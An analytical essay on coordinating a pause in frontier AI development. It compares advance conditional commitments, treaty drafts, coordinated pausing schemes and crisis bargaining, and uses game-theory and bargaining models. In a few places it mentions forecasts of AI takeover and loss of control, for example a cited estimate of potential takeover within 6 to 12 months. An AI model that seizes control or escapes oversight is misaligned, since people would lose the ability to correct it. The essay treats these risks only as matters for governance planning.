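# Agreeing in advance or bargaining in the crisis: how AI developers and governments could coordinate in a short window

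## The choice between agreeing early and bargaining late

AI companies and governments may need to slow down or restrict the development of the most capable AI models. They would have to act together, because a company or country that slows down alone mostly gives its lead to someone else. They can agree beforehand what each will do under stated conditions, or they can wait to bargain until the danger is visible, when they will know far more about it but have far less time. The wiser choice depends on how fast people reach agreement under pressure and how well earlier promises hold up when it is time to act on them.

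Suppose that in 2027 a frontier developer (a company training AI models at or near the most capable level) finds that its newest model can do most AI research unaided. Two rivals are three or four months behind. The next large training run starts in five weeks, and if the new model designs it, the company's researchers expect to understand little about the resulting model. The company's leaders want everyone to stop for a while, so they call the rivals and then the US government.

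The case is invented, but it is close to real events. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Largely on that evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

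People negotiating by telephone during the crisis would first have to settle whether only the leader stops, or the three leading companies, or the Chinese developers too. They would also have to define stopping, since a company could halt new training runs and still let its finished model do research. They would need someone to check compliance, and someone to decide whether the model really can do "most AI research", since rivals would have only the leader's word for it. They would also have to agree on how the halt would end, because few companies will enter one indefinitely.

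### What a promise made in advance contains

A conditional commitment is a promise, made in advance, to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. In AI it is usually an if-then commitment. As a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work if they are not. In the primer's worked example, the capability is advice good enough to give a malicious amateur, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

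A complete commitment has six parts, which answer the questions from the telephone call. Suppose the three companies had signed one a year earlier. The *trigger*, the condition that brings it into effect, might be a model completing four fifths of a fixed set of research tasks without help. The *adjudicator*, who decides whether that has happened, might be a panel of outside evaluators with ten days to vote. The *action* is a halt to training runs above a certain size. The *lifting condition*, which ends the halt, might be met when the same panel finds that the safeguards named in the agreement work, or when ninety days have passed. *Verification* is how the parties check on each other, such as by having inspectors read data-centre logs. The *penalty* is what a party loses by cheating, such as a large deposit.

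An advantage of signing early is that the parties don't have to agree about the future. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, someone who expects the dangerous capability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can accept the same if-then commitment, since the sceptic expects it to require little beyond the testing. Agreement is no longer this easy once the trigger is close and everyone can see who will bear the burden.

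The adjudicator is the easiest part to underrate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. So a developer and a well-informed outsider could disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed, even with the same non-public data. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its independent assessment, so a rival company or foreign government is in a poor position to judge for itself. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the capabilities that matter here are also getting harder to measure.

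### Why nobody wants to stop alone

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have said openly that no lab can slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard diagnosis, but whether it is right depends on how dangerous the parties think the race is.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people at most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either holds back at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates,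 the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c because of the added danger.

Abraham and colleagues keep the symbols. Putting in A = 10, B = 2, x = 1/4 and a small danger, c = 1, gives this table, with country 1's payoff first in each cell:

| c = 1 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
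| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Holding back together yields 6 each, the average of 10 and 2. But whatever country 2 does, country 1 does better by accelerating (7 beats 6, and 5 beats 3). Country 2 reasons likewise, and both end up with 5. That is a prisoner's dilemma. Raise the danger to c = 4 and the table changes character:

| c = 4 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
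|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now neither country gains by breaking ranks, since its payoff would fall from 6 to 4. Game theorists call this a coordination game. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence has this structure and calls it a trust dilemma. The gain from breaking ranks disappears at c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 with these numbers.

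But in the right-hand column of both tables, where the rival accelerates, country 1 loses two points by holding back, and it would lose the same two points at any level of danger. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country is enough to cause the full harm to both, so holding back alone makes neither safer. Greater danger makes a joint halt more stable once it exists, but it doesn't make halting alone any more attractive.

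*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, expresses the danger needed to move from the first table to the second as a probability of ruin. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance is enough; if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1 percent is enough. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the safe course leaves both players better off once the maximum accumulated risk passes about 13 percent, although the unsafe move stays tempting in every round. These figures depend on payoffs that nobody has measured, but they suggest that a person can want a joint halt without thinking catastrophe likely.

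The tables above don't account for the telephone call having a leader and followers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead, and assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. If the winner takes everything, technological uncertainty is low, and the leader would win an even contest 88 percent of the time, the paper's formulas imply that the leader prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4 times the value of a safe win. The laggard will join the pause only above about 3.6 times. Between those thresholds, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which the paper calls Subversion. The laggard may therefore be the party that most needs persuading.

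In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms, with no government involved, would choose pacing, the word that came into use in 2026 for deliberately slowing frontier development short of stopping it. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low and pace when it is high, and either can happen in between. But if a firm can hide its internal capabilities until release, it can build a bigger lead before the other responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The leading developer in the invented case could hide its capabilities in this way before the telephone call.

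Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive, with both countries threatening to accelerate permanently if either does. Suppose the first table still applies, and each round without AGI also gives the countries 1 each if both hold back, 0.5 each if both accelerate, and 1.5 to a country that accelerates alone. Restraint then holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one half. Above that, future rounds are too unlikely for the threat to deter either country. The model keeps this chance constant, so it only suggests what would happen if the chance rose over time, but two parties may keep an informal understanding for years and lose it just as the danger arrives. An early agreement that relies on goodwill would fail in the same way, which is why the penalty belongs among the six parts.

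### Four degrees of preparation

The most thorough preparation is a fully specified, binding conditional commitment. When the trigger is met, the panel votes and the training runs stop without any negotiation.

A standing procedure settles less in advance. The parties agree on who meets, how fast and with what powers, but not on what the meeting will decide. In the invented case, the three chief executives and two officials would have to meet within 48 hours and might have authority to impose a short halt while they talk, but they would still need to decide what to do afterwards.

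An off-the-shelf agreement turns this around. Somebody drafts the text before the crisis and leaves it unsigned, or signed but dormant, until there is the will to adopt it. The definitions and inspection rules are ready, and nobody has promised anything. The last possibility is to prepare nothing and rely on the telephone. (Actual proposals, by now fairly numerous, often mix these.)

When developers and governments prepare the most, the typical failure is that their commitments don't fit the crisis that occurs. For example, companies might have promised not to sell any model that could coach a novice through building a weapon, but the emergency involves a model that nobody plans to sell and that is working on its own successor inside the company. The Carnegie Endowment concedes more generally that the risks that get attention today may not be the ones that matter, and that people may handle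 some risks better by noticing and reacting than by committing beforehand.

Without preparation, the typical failure is deadlock, in which the parties fail to agree in time even though all of them would gain from some agreement. For example, the three companies might all want a two-month halt but spend five weeks arguing over whose inspectors may enter whose data centres, and then start the training run they had meant to put off. Game theorists also use "deadlock" differently, for a game in which both sides prefer racing.

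The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, ineffective measures may become entrenched, but if they wait for conclusive data, society stays exposed. The parties to an agreement can settle some parts early and leave others until later. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes preparations that can wait from those that cannot, and the same distinction applies to the parts of a commitment. The parties could choose the exact level of a trigger in an afternoon, late in the process and with better information, but training inspectors takes longer and has to start earlier.

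### Who has to agree, and how long they have

The list of parties is short. It includes a handful of US companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The US and Chinese governments matter because each can compel the companies on its own territory but not those on the other's. Allied states matter mainly where they host data centres or supply chips or chipmaking machines. Each added party probably makes coordination harder. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would shrink the range of conditions under which a pause is rational.

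A few US companies could conceivably reach an understanding among themselves in weeks. But Axios found that American labs and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself, so a four-month lead may be shorter than it appears.

The time available is the window, the period between the recognised start of an AI emergency and the point after which coordination no longer changes the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, has a name for the far end, the "Point of No Return", and expects the loss of control over events to be gradual, with no single moment when it happens. Nobody forecasts the window as such. Forecasters estimate how long AI would take to get from one milestone to another, and they disagree widely:

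| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) | December 2025 | From fully automated coding to superintelligence: 30 percent chance of under one year, 60 percent of under three (Eli Lifland's own odds) |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* | February 2026 | The same passage, late 2027 to mid-2029, if progress keeps to 65 percent of the pace in their earlier scenario |
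| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superintelligence in about a year, on a simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes AI software can keep improving itself |
| Paul Christiano, as Mowshowitz reports | November 2026 | Potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months |

Much of the disagreement is about the strength of one feedback loop. AI that does AI research makes better AI, but good research ideas also become harder to find, and experiments need computing power, which better ideas do not supply. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last and the passage takes months. If it is weaker, progress waits for more chips, and in some of the AI Futures Project's simulations the explosion fizzles out. The estimates are also unstable. In August 2026, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration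 that its forecasters inferred from METR's assessment three months later. Mowshowitz, though he takes the danger as seriously as they do, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress before 2030 would slow, continue at the same pace, or speed up dramatically.

The window for coordination opens only when people recognise the emergency. If the critical period lasts six months and the evaluators and the company spend the first four disputing whether a threshold was crossed, only eight weeks remain. A faster adjudicator would therefore lengthen the window by the time saved. The crisis may also come later than expected, and Mowshowitz warns equally against plans that need more time than 2027 may allow and plans that collapse if nothing happens in 2027. A halt with no workable condition for lifting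 it would be a plan of the second kind.

Nobody has yet lived through the telephone call, so evidence on how to prepare for it has to come from several sources, none of them quite adequate. Bargaining theory can explain why parties who would all gain from a deal still put it off, but its answers change with the payoffs, as the results in the two tables do. Experiments show how people actually behave, but at far lower stakes. Past crises show how long it took to get from the first alarm to a signed agreement, though failed negotiations are less well documented. Agreements that governments made in advance and later needed are the best test of how poorly an early agreement can fit the crisis that follows. The AI companies' own if-then commitments, and their bargaining over pacing in the second half of 2026, involve the right parties and the right technology, but there are few cases and the outcome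 is still open. Competition law and inspection technology give the clearest numbers, because it takes a certain amount of time to get permission to coordinate and the means to check on a rival, however willing the parties are.

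## Proposals for preparing AI developers and governments in advance

Written proposals already cover much of what the companies in the invented case would have to settle by telephone. They range from a complete treaty with specific numbers to a single sentence in which a company says what it expects it would do. All of them can be criticized as too rigid, especially the treaty, because it fixes the most in advance.

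### A full treaty, with guesses for numbers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) could cause human extinction. They want a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead it and press other countries to join.

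The draft bans training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer has to show its code and data beforehand, and inspectors from both the US and China, present at the facility, have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take roughly a week to perform 10²² operations and would take about two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft therefore requires governments to move only larger clusters into declared, monitored sites, and gives them 120 days to do it.

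The upper limit is below the amount of computation developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then near the state of the art, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 existing models exceed the limit. A limit on computing power alone would not hold back capabilities for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, so after one year a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with a training run at the limit. They would therefore also ban research that advances frontier AI, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

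They say their numbers "should still be treated only as guesses". They would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing is used to train it, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. To deal with misfit (the gap between what a commitment prescribes and what the crisis requires), they propose a fast way to amend the text. The head of the treaty's technical body can immediately change the thresholds or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members are the US and China, and each has a veto.

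So the treaty could adapt within a day, but the change would last only a month unless the two governments reached an agreement in the middle of the crisis. They would have to do that without a treaty too, but if they failed there would then be no limits, whereas under the treaty the old limits would still apply.

The draft leaves largely open the conditions for lifting its restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest they might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. Older treaties give little guidance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed eight cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none that states the conditions under which the treaty has achieved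 its purpose and may end. Most set rules for how a dissatisfied state can leave.

Finke then graded the possible ways of ending an AI agreement. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the danger much better, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent. Finke therefore recommends fixing the restrictions now and deciding later on the conditions for relaxing them. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the parties could not accept them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The notice would give the other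 parties time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

This scheme lets the parties sign before they know what safety will look like, but the agreement may also lapse on a set date. Finke concedes that if developers expect no renewal, they can spend the last months before a fixed expiry preparing to sprint. Four months' notice is short for a treaty, since only 28 percent of the 86 agreements in one comparison have shorter notice periods, but it is a large part of the 6 to 12 months that Paul Christiano gives for a potential AI takeover.

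### Triggers for one company, and for all of them

If-then commitments settle less in advance, because they leave the company to work out how to test for the dangerous capability and what counts as enough protection. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea with METR in 2023 and set it out in the 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a fairly detailed version, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025.

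Testers cannot directly check whether a model can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, because they would have to give novices the model and see whether they succeed. They use easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from dangerous, but passing them doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the company acts when its tests suggest that the capability is near. This trigger will inevitably give some false alarms.

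Karnofsky answers the charge of rigidity by describing all this as "experimenting and prototyping". He expected many of the tests and protections of 2024 to look ill-conceived after a year or two. He wanted companies to learn from their mistakes before governments wrote anything into law, which he thought might be possible from about 2026. He also points out that some protections are worth having whichever danger arrives. A company that has learned to guard its model weights (the files that contain the trained model) against foreign spies will also benefit in crises that nobody has thought of.

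The weak point of voluntary commitments is competition. Karnofsky suggests that early ones include an escape clause that frees the company if someone who has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. The clause is reasonable for a company acting alone, but in the invented case, where the leader's rivals are three or four months behind, it would release the leader just when the commitment was supposed to matter.

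A year before the primer appeared, Alaga and Schuett proposed a trigger that also stops competitors, in *Coordinated pausing*. They were then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme starts with tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and publishes no related research. Other developers receive notice and do the same with their similar models. The first developer then contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Everyone resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett think should perhaps be stricter than the one that started the pause.

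They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the power:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | Developers together |
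| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

The voluntary version adapts fastest, since one bad incident can change public expectations sooner than lawyers can amend a contract. Alaga and Schuett still prefer any of the other versions, because nothing makes a developer comply with the voluntary one. Under a contract, a developer could pay the penalty and carry on, and the contract itself might violate competition law. They think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both worthwhile and feasible.

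Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a model must be to start a pause, which they call one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. They also do not define a "similar" model, and in the invented case that definition would decide whether the two rivals had to stop. An auditor with discretion can settle both questions when the time comes and update the tests as new dangers appear, so this version handles surprises better than a list of thresholds would. But every developer then has to trust one organisation with a decision that could cost the developer billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett also note that if each company had its own auditor, some trailing developers might want to trigger a pause in order to catch up.

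### A pledge that counts signatures

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted online in May 2026, proposes an agreement among researchers that would not involve their companies. Each researcher would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. The suggested labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would check each signer's employment and keep signers' names secret until the condition was met, but it would publish a running count for each lab without naming the labs.

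The pledge's wording is nearly complete, apart from N and K, which a survey of lab employees would help to choose. Signers could withdraw if their circumstances changed. Unusually, the pledge is triggered by a number of signatures. Nobody has to define a dangerous capability or decide for everyone whether a model has it, because each researcher makes that judgment privately when signing. This largely avoids the objection that the threshold is technically wrong, but the pledge can easily take effect at the wrong time, since the last signature needed might arrive a year before or after the danger.

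The pledge might also never take effect. Its condition requires N people at every lab, so the least willing of the seven labs can block it. Researchers in China may face government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs, and a foreign researcher in the US on an H-1B work visa would have 60 days after being dismissed to find a new sponsor. The proposer thinks that even a pledge that never took effect would show how far the industry can be expected to restrain itself.

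A worse problem with relying on a strike is that it slows AI development only while the labs need their researchers. The proposer agreed in the discussion below the post that researchers may not be able to have a major impact for much longer. In the invented case, the model already does most of the research, so it could continue during a strike.

### Promising a pause and leaving the treaties until later

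The philosopher William MacAskill proposes setting the date of the negotiation in advance and leaving its result almost entirely open. The research organisation Forethought published his note *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, and its *Articles by William MacAskill* lists the note under 26 January 2026. He says the note is work in progress and that he does not plan to pursue the idea further. He uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a speed-up in technological progress comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, perhaps within a few months or years.

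Under MacAskill's plan, a panel of leading experts declares when an intelligence explosion has begun. The panel consults technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics, but its members make the decision. The US will have promised in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when this happens, and it hosts a convention during that month. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from actions such as stealing model weights. The delegates draft treaties on issues that lack rules, including further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill expects the US would probably still have the final say. He compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the US largely wrote.

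Timing is central to the plan. The panel should act before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before one country is so far ahead that the others can no longer threaten it. But it should wait until the explosion is visibly close, because by then people will know more about how events are likely to unfold, and the signs will have alarmed more of them, including political leaders. They will also have much better AI to help them deliberate, which could make a month of negotiation far more productive than a month today. MacAskill adds that a declared threshold gives politicians a distinct event to respond to, which they find easier than responding to a gradual process.

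Scher and colleagues reject waiting. Because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, a plan to stop development just in time may stop it too late. Once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people run the model, which requires more invasive inspection. While governments wait, chips spread and states may build secret data centres. Supporters and opponents of waiting disagree about how much warning there will be. The benefit and the danger of waiting may also arrive together, because a model that can help diplomats draft a dozen treaties in a month can probably do a good deal of AI research as well.

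MacAskill raises most of the obvious objections himself. The most serious is that the plan helps mainly if progress speeds up over several months or a few years. Some time may pass between the panel's declaration and the opening of the convention, so if AI goes from the threshold to superintelligence in days or weeks, the delegates will meet when the explosion is already well under way. If it takes much longer than a few years, ordinary politics can cope and a convention is unnecessary, though holding one does little harm. MacAskill thinks the intermediate speed is the most likely, and the forecasts in the previous section are mostly consistent with his view.

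For the fast case, he replies that countries could agree beforehand to start the pause as soon as the panel declares that the threshold has been crossed. That would help, but it partly supports the other side's argument, because the faster someone expects progress to be, the more of the convention's work has to happen before the crisis. A panel would also need access to the labs' unpublished results. Otherwise, the companies and their critics could spend the first weeks arguing about whether the threshold had been crossed, as METR and Anthropic have already done on a smaller scale.

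He is less troubled by the objection that a leading country has no reason to pause. By pausing, the US would make it less likely that others steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first, and its leaders may be uneasy about an upheaval in which they could lose their positions. He admits that a month may be too long if the lead is only a few months, and that it gives the laggards another month to steal. A commenter on the note asked what would happen if the explosion never came, or if the panel announced one by mistake. The same commenter saw an advantage in scepticism, since countries that expect never to have to keep their promises may promise more. Sceptics may likewise sign an if-then commitment because it requires nothing of them yet, but such a country may try to back out when it has to act.

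MacAskill considers writing substantive rules as soon as possible the most compelling alternative to a scheduled convention. Writing them early would mean doing without the better information and AI assistance available later. He also thinks that scheduling a convention would encourage people to draft rules in advance, as they often do before a constitutional convention.

### Texts in a drawer and statements of intent

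Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, made drafting off-the-shelf agreements before a crisis its main recommendation in 2026. Its researchers argue that governments in a crisis have no time to negotiate from scratch, and that crises mostly activate mechanisms that already exist. Their main precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, for which a US-led draft had been ready for years.

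Three features are supposed to make such a text usable. First, its core, which covers scope, main obligations, language and general terms for compliance, stays fixed. Second, to avoid rigidity, the other parts are replaceable, so governments can choose the sectors, actors and institutions that fit the crisis. They would use one set of modules for an AI-designed pathogen and another for an autonomous weapon. Third, the text relies on existing enforcement bodies.

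This seems sensible for definitions and inspection procedures, which are slow to write and fairly neutral. It is less convincing for the hardest questions, which are the details of enforcement, the sharing of burdens and the limits on sovereignty. Chatham House would postpone these until governments approve the text, but they are the most likely to cause deadlock. In the invented case, the companies would have an agreed definition of a training run but could still spend five weeks negotiating who has to stop first.

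According to Chatham House, international organisations can activate their own crisis procedures without a new treaty, and national governments can give themselves emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, including the power to temporarily restrict AI systems. A government can adopt these powers in advance without a rival's agreement, but they apply only within its own borders.

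The least binding form of preparation is a statement of what a developer or government would probably do. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (published on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American) that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors. They thought it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They wrote that if developers had systems for checking on each other, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

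Anthropic's statement is more useful as a list of what is missing than as a commitment. Anthropic says that a credible pause needs several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that somebody has to specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would adjudicate. It specifies none of these itself. Its condition also depends on verification that does not exist yet, and it notes that earlier regimes of this kind, such as the one for intermediate-range nuclear missiles, took decades to build. Anthropic thinks one lab could pause immediately, but that this would be much less valuable because it would mostly change who is in front.

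The statement prescribes so little that it can hardly turn out to be wrong, and it would not stop anything by itself. If three developers each say they will pause when the others do, they keep their word whether they all pause or all race, so somebody still has to arrange the first step. According to Fortune (2026), employees of leading labs did not pledge to stop in their joint statement in July, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. This is similar to what Anthropic had found missing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* is sceptical even of this, and describes Anthropic's proposal as an "extremely complex" process of arms control.

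### The case against committing now

One argument against early commitments is that the thresholds will be wrong, and the people who propose them largely agree. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, Alaga and Schuett leave theirs blank, and Karnofsky expected his to age badly. A threshold that is too high won't be triggered by the dangerous model, while one that is too low makes people forgo useful AI and may reduce support for acting on the next alarm. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, worries that badly judged restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. He also fears an "overhang", in which progress builds up during a pause and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it.

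These are good reasons not to fix numbers early with no plan for changing them. They apply less to deciding early who may change the numbers and how quickly, as the better proposals do. They also apply more to pausing now than to promising now to pause later. MacAskill makes the best case for waiting, and even his plan requires the US to commit in advance to the month-long pause. Without that commitment, there might be no time to use the better information.

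The worry that early terms favour incumbents is harder to dismiss. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, companies that trained large models before the agreement could keep offering them, while newcomers could not legally train equivalents. The US and China would each hold a veto over the rules, and other countries would have to take part on terms those two control. Scher and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the two countries already hold the power, and a larger council would indeed be slower. In MacAskill's convention, other countries contribute while the US probably decides. Concentration of power is one of Carlsmith's main concerns about international restraint, and the problem is worse if the agreement has no good way to end. Restrictions that expire or come up for renewal, as Finke proposes, would at least give the excluded countries a date on which to object.

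Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, so a one-month pause would use up about a seventh of it, and a six-month pause nearly all of it. This is a strong objection to a long American pause without China, but a weaker one to a commitment that takes effect only if China verifiably stops too. Such a commitment, however, lets China prevent the pause.

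How much the objection should count depends on what China would do otherwise. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, illustrates the coordination game described earlier with invented odds of extinction: 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. With odds like these, racing may make sense only if the rival races too, so a government that assumes China will race can bring about the race it fears. But Carlsmith admits that some leaders may not believe in the danger at all, and they would race whatever the other side did.

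China may have more reason to accept modest terms than people in this debate usually assume. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a delay of a few weeks between generations of models could set the top Chinese labs back less than the leading American one, especially if they could use the time to catch up. It compares this with the SALT talks on nuclear arms, in which the Soviet Union could prefer a freeze that preserved a small American lead to an unlimited race that it might lose badly. However, opponents of such a deal in Washington fear the same chance to catch up that would make it attractive to Beijing.

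## What bargaining and contract theory says about timing

Washington and Beijing may want different versions of a halt but each prefer any version to none. Whether they agree in time depends on how long each holds out for its preferred version. The war of attrition is a standard economic model of such contests.

### Why both sides wait when waiting hurts them

Suppose two parties could sign either of two agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but they disagree about which is better, and each waits for the other to give in. Each party loses c for each month of waiting, and getting its preferred agreement instead of the other is worth D.

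A party that holds out for another month loses c in exchange for a chance that its opponent gives in, which would be worth D. The party would wait if that chance multiplied by D were more than c, and give in at once if it were less. For both to remain willing to wait, with neither sure of winning, the two amounts must be equal, so each party must concede at a rate of c/D a month. Since either concession ends the contest, it ends at a rate of 2c/D a month and lasts D/(2c) months on average.

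With D = 12 and c = 1, the average wait is six months. If a crisis makes delay four times as harmful (c = 4), the average wait falls to a month and a half. In the invented case, where the next training run starts in five weeks, the chance of settling before then would rise from about 17 percent to about 54 percent.

But the crisis may also raise D. If the terms of a halt help determine who controls the most powerful technology in the world, the better terms might be worth 48 instead of 12, and the average wait would again be six months. Alarm shortens the talks only if it raises the cost of delay proportionally more than the value of winning.

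By waiting, the parties also lose as much between them as the amount they are fighting over, D. Two parties that each lose 1 a month for six months lose 12 in total, which equals D, and so do two that each lose 4 a month for a month and a half. So when a crisis speeds up the talks by making delay more dangerous, waiting does the same total damage in less time.

### A long future makes hard bargaining worthwhile

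Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, combined this contest with the problem of keeping the agreement afterwards. In his model, two states first hold out over which of two deals to adopt. Once one gives in, the deal takes effect, and each state is tempted to cheat. A state that cheats gains until the other notices, and then cooperation ends for good.

A deal is easier to enforce if both states care about the future, because they then have more to lose from a breakdown. It is also easier to enforce if they can detect cheating quickly. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that an even deal is worth 0.5 a month to each state, undetected cheating brings in 5 a month, and a breakdown costs 1 a month. If the relationship has a 1 percent chance of ending each month, Fearon's formula implies that the deal survives even if cheating goes unnoticed for 29 months. If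 the relationship will end in six months on average, the states have to catch cheating within about 1.7 months.

However, a long future also makes states bargain harder, because better terms bring benefits for longer and a state that cares about the future loses little by conceding next year instead of today. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and the states discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they take an average of one year to agree. If they discounted the future by 5 percent, his formula would give two years.

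A short time horizon therefore makes agreements easier to reach and harder to enforce. Fearon's examples of quick bargaining include central banks that agree to support a currency together, because the gains disappear if they delay. Territorial disputes, such as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands, are at the other extreme. A settlement there would last indefinitely, and neither side has given way.

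AI negotiations may be slow even when the parties have little time to agree, because the consequences of the terms could last for decades. A two-month halt, for example, might settle which country or company is ahead when superintelligence arrives. If so, the parties would haggle as they would over a border, and they would have no more time to punish cheating than the central banks have.

Fearon adds that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. They may avoid talks, or sign something vague for political reasons. In the 1950s, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was more interested in winning the propaganda battle over arms control than in reaching agreements. Serious bargaining came in the early 1960s, over atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could easily detect. By this reasoning, a vague AI agreement may mean that its signatories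 don't expect to be able to check on each other.

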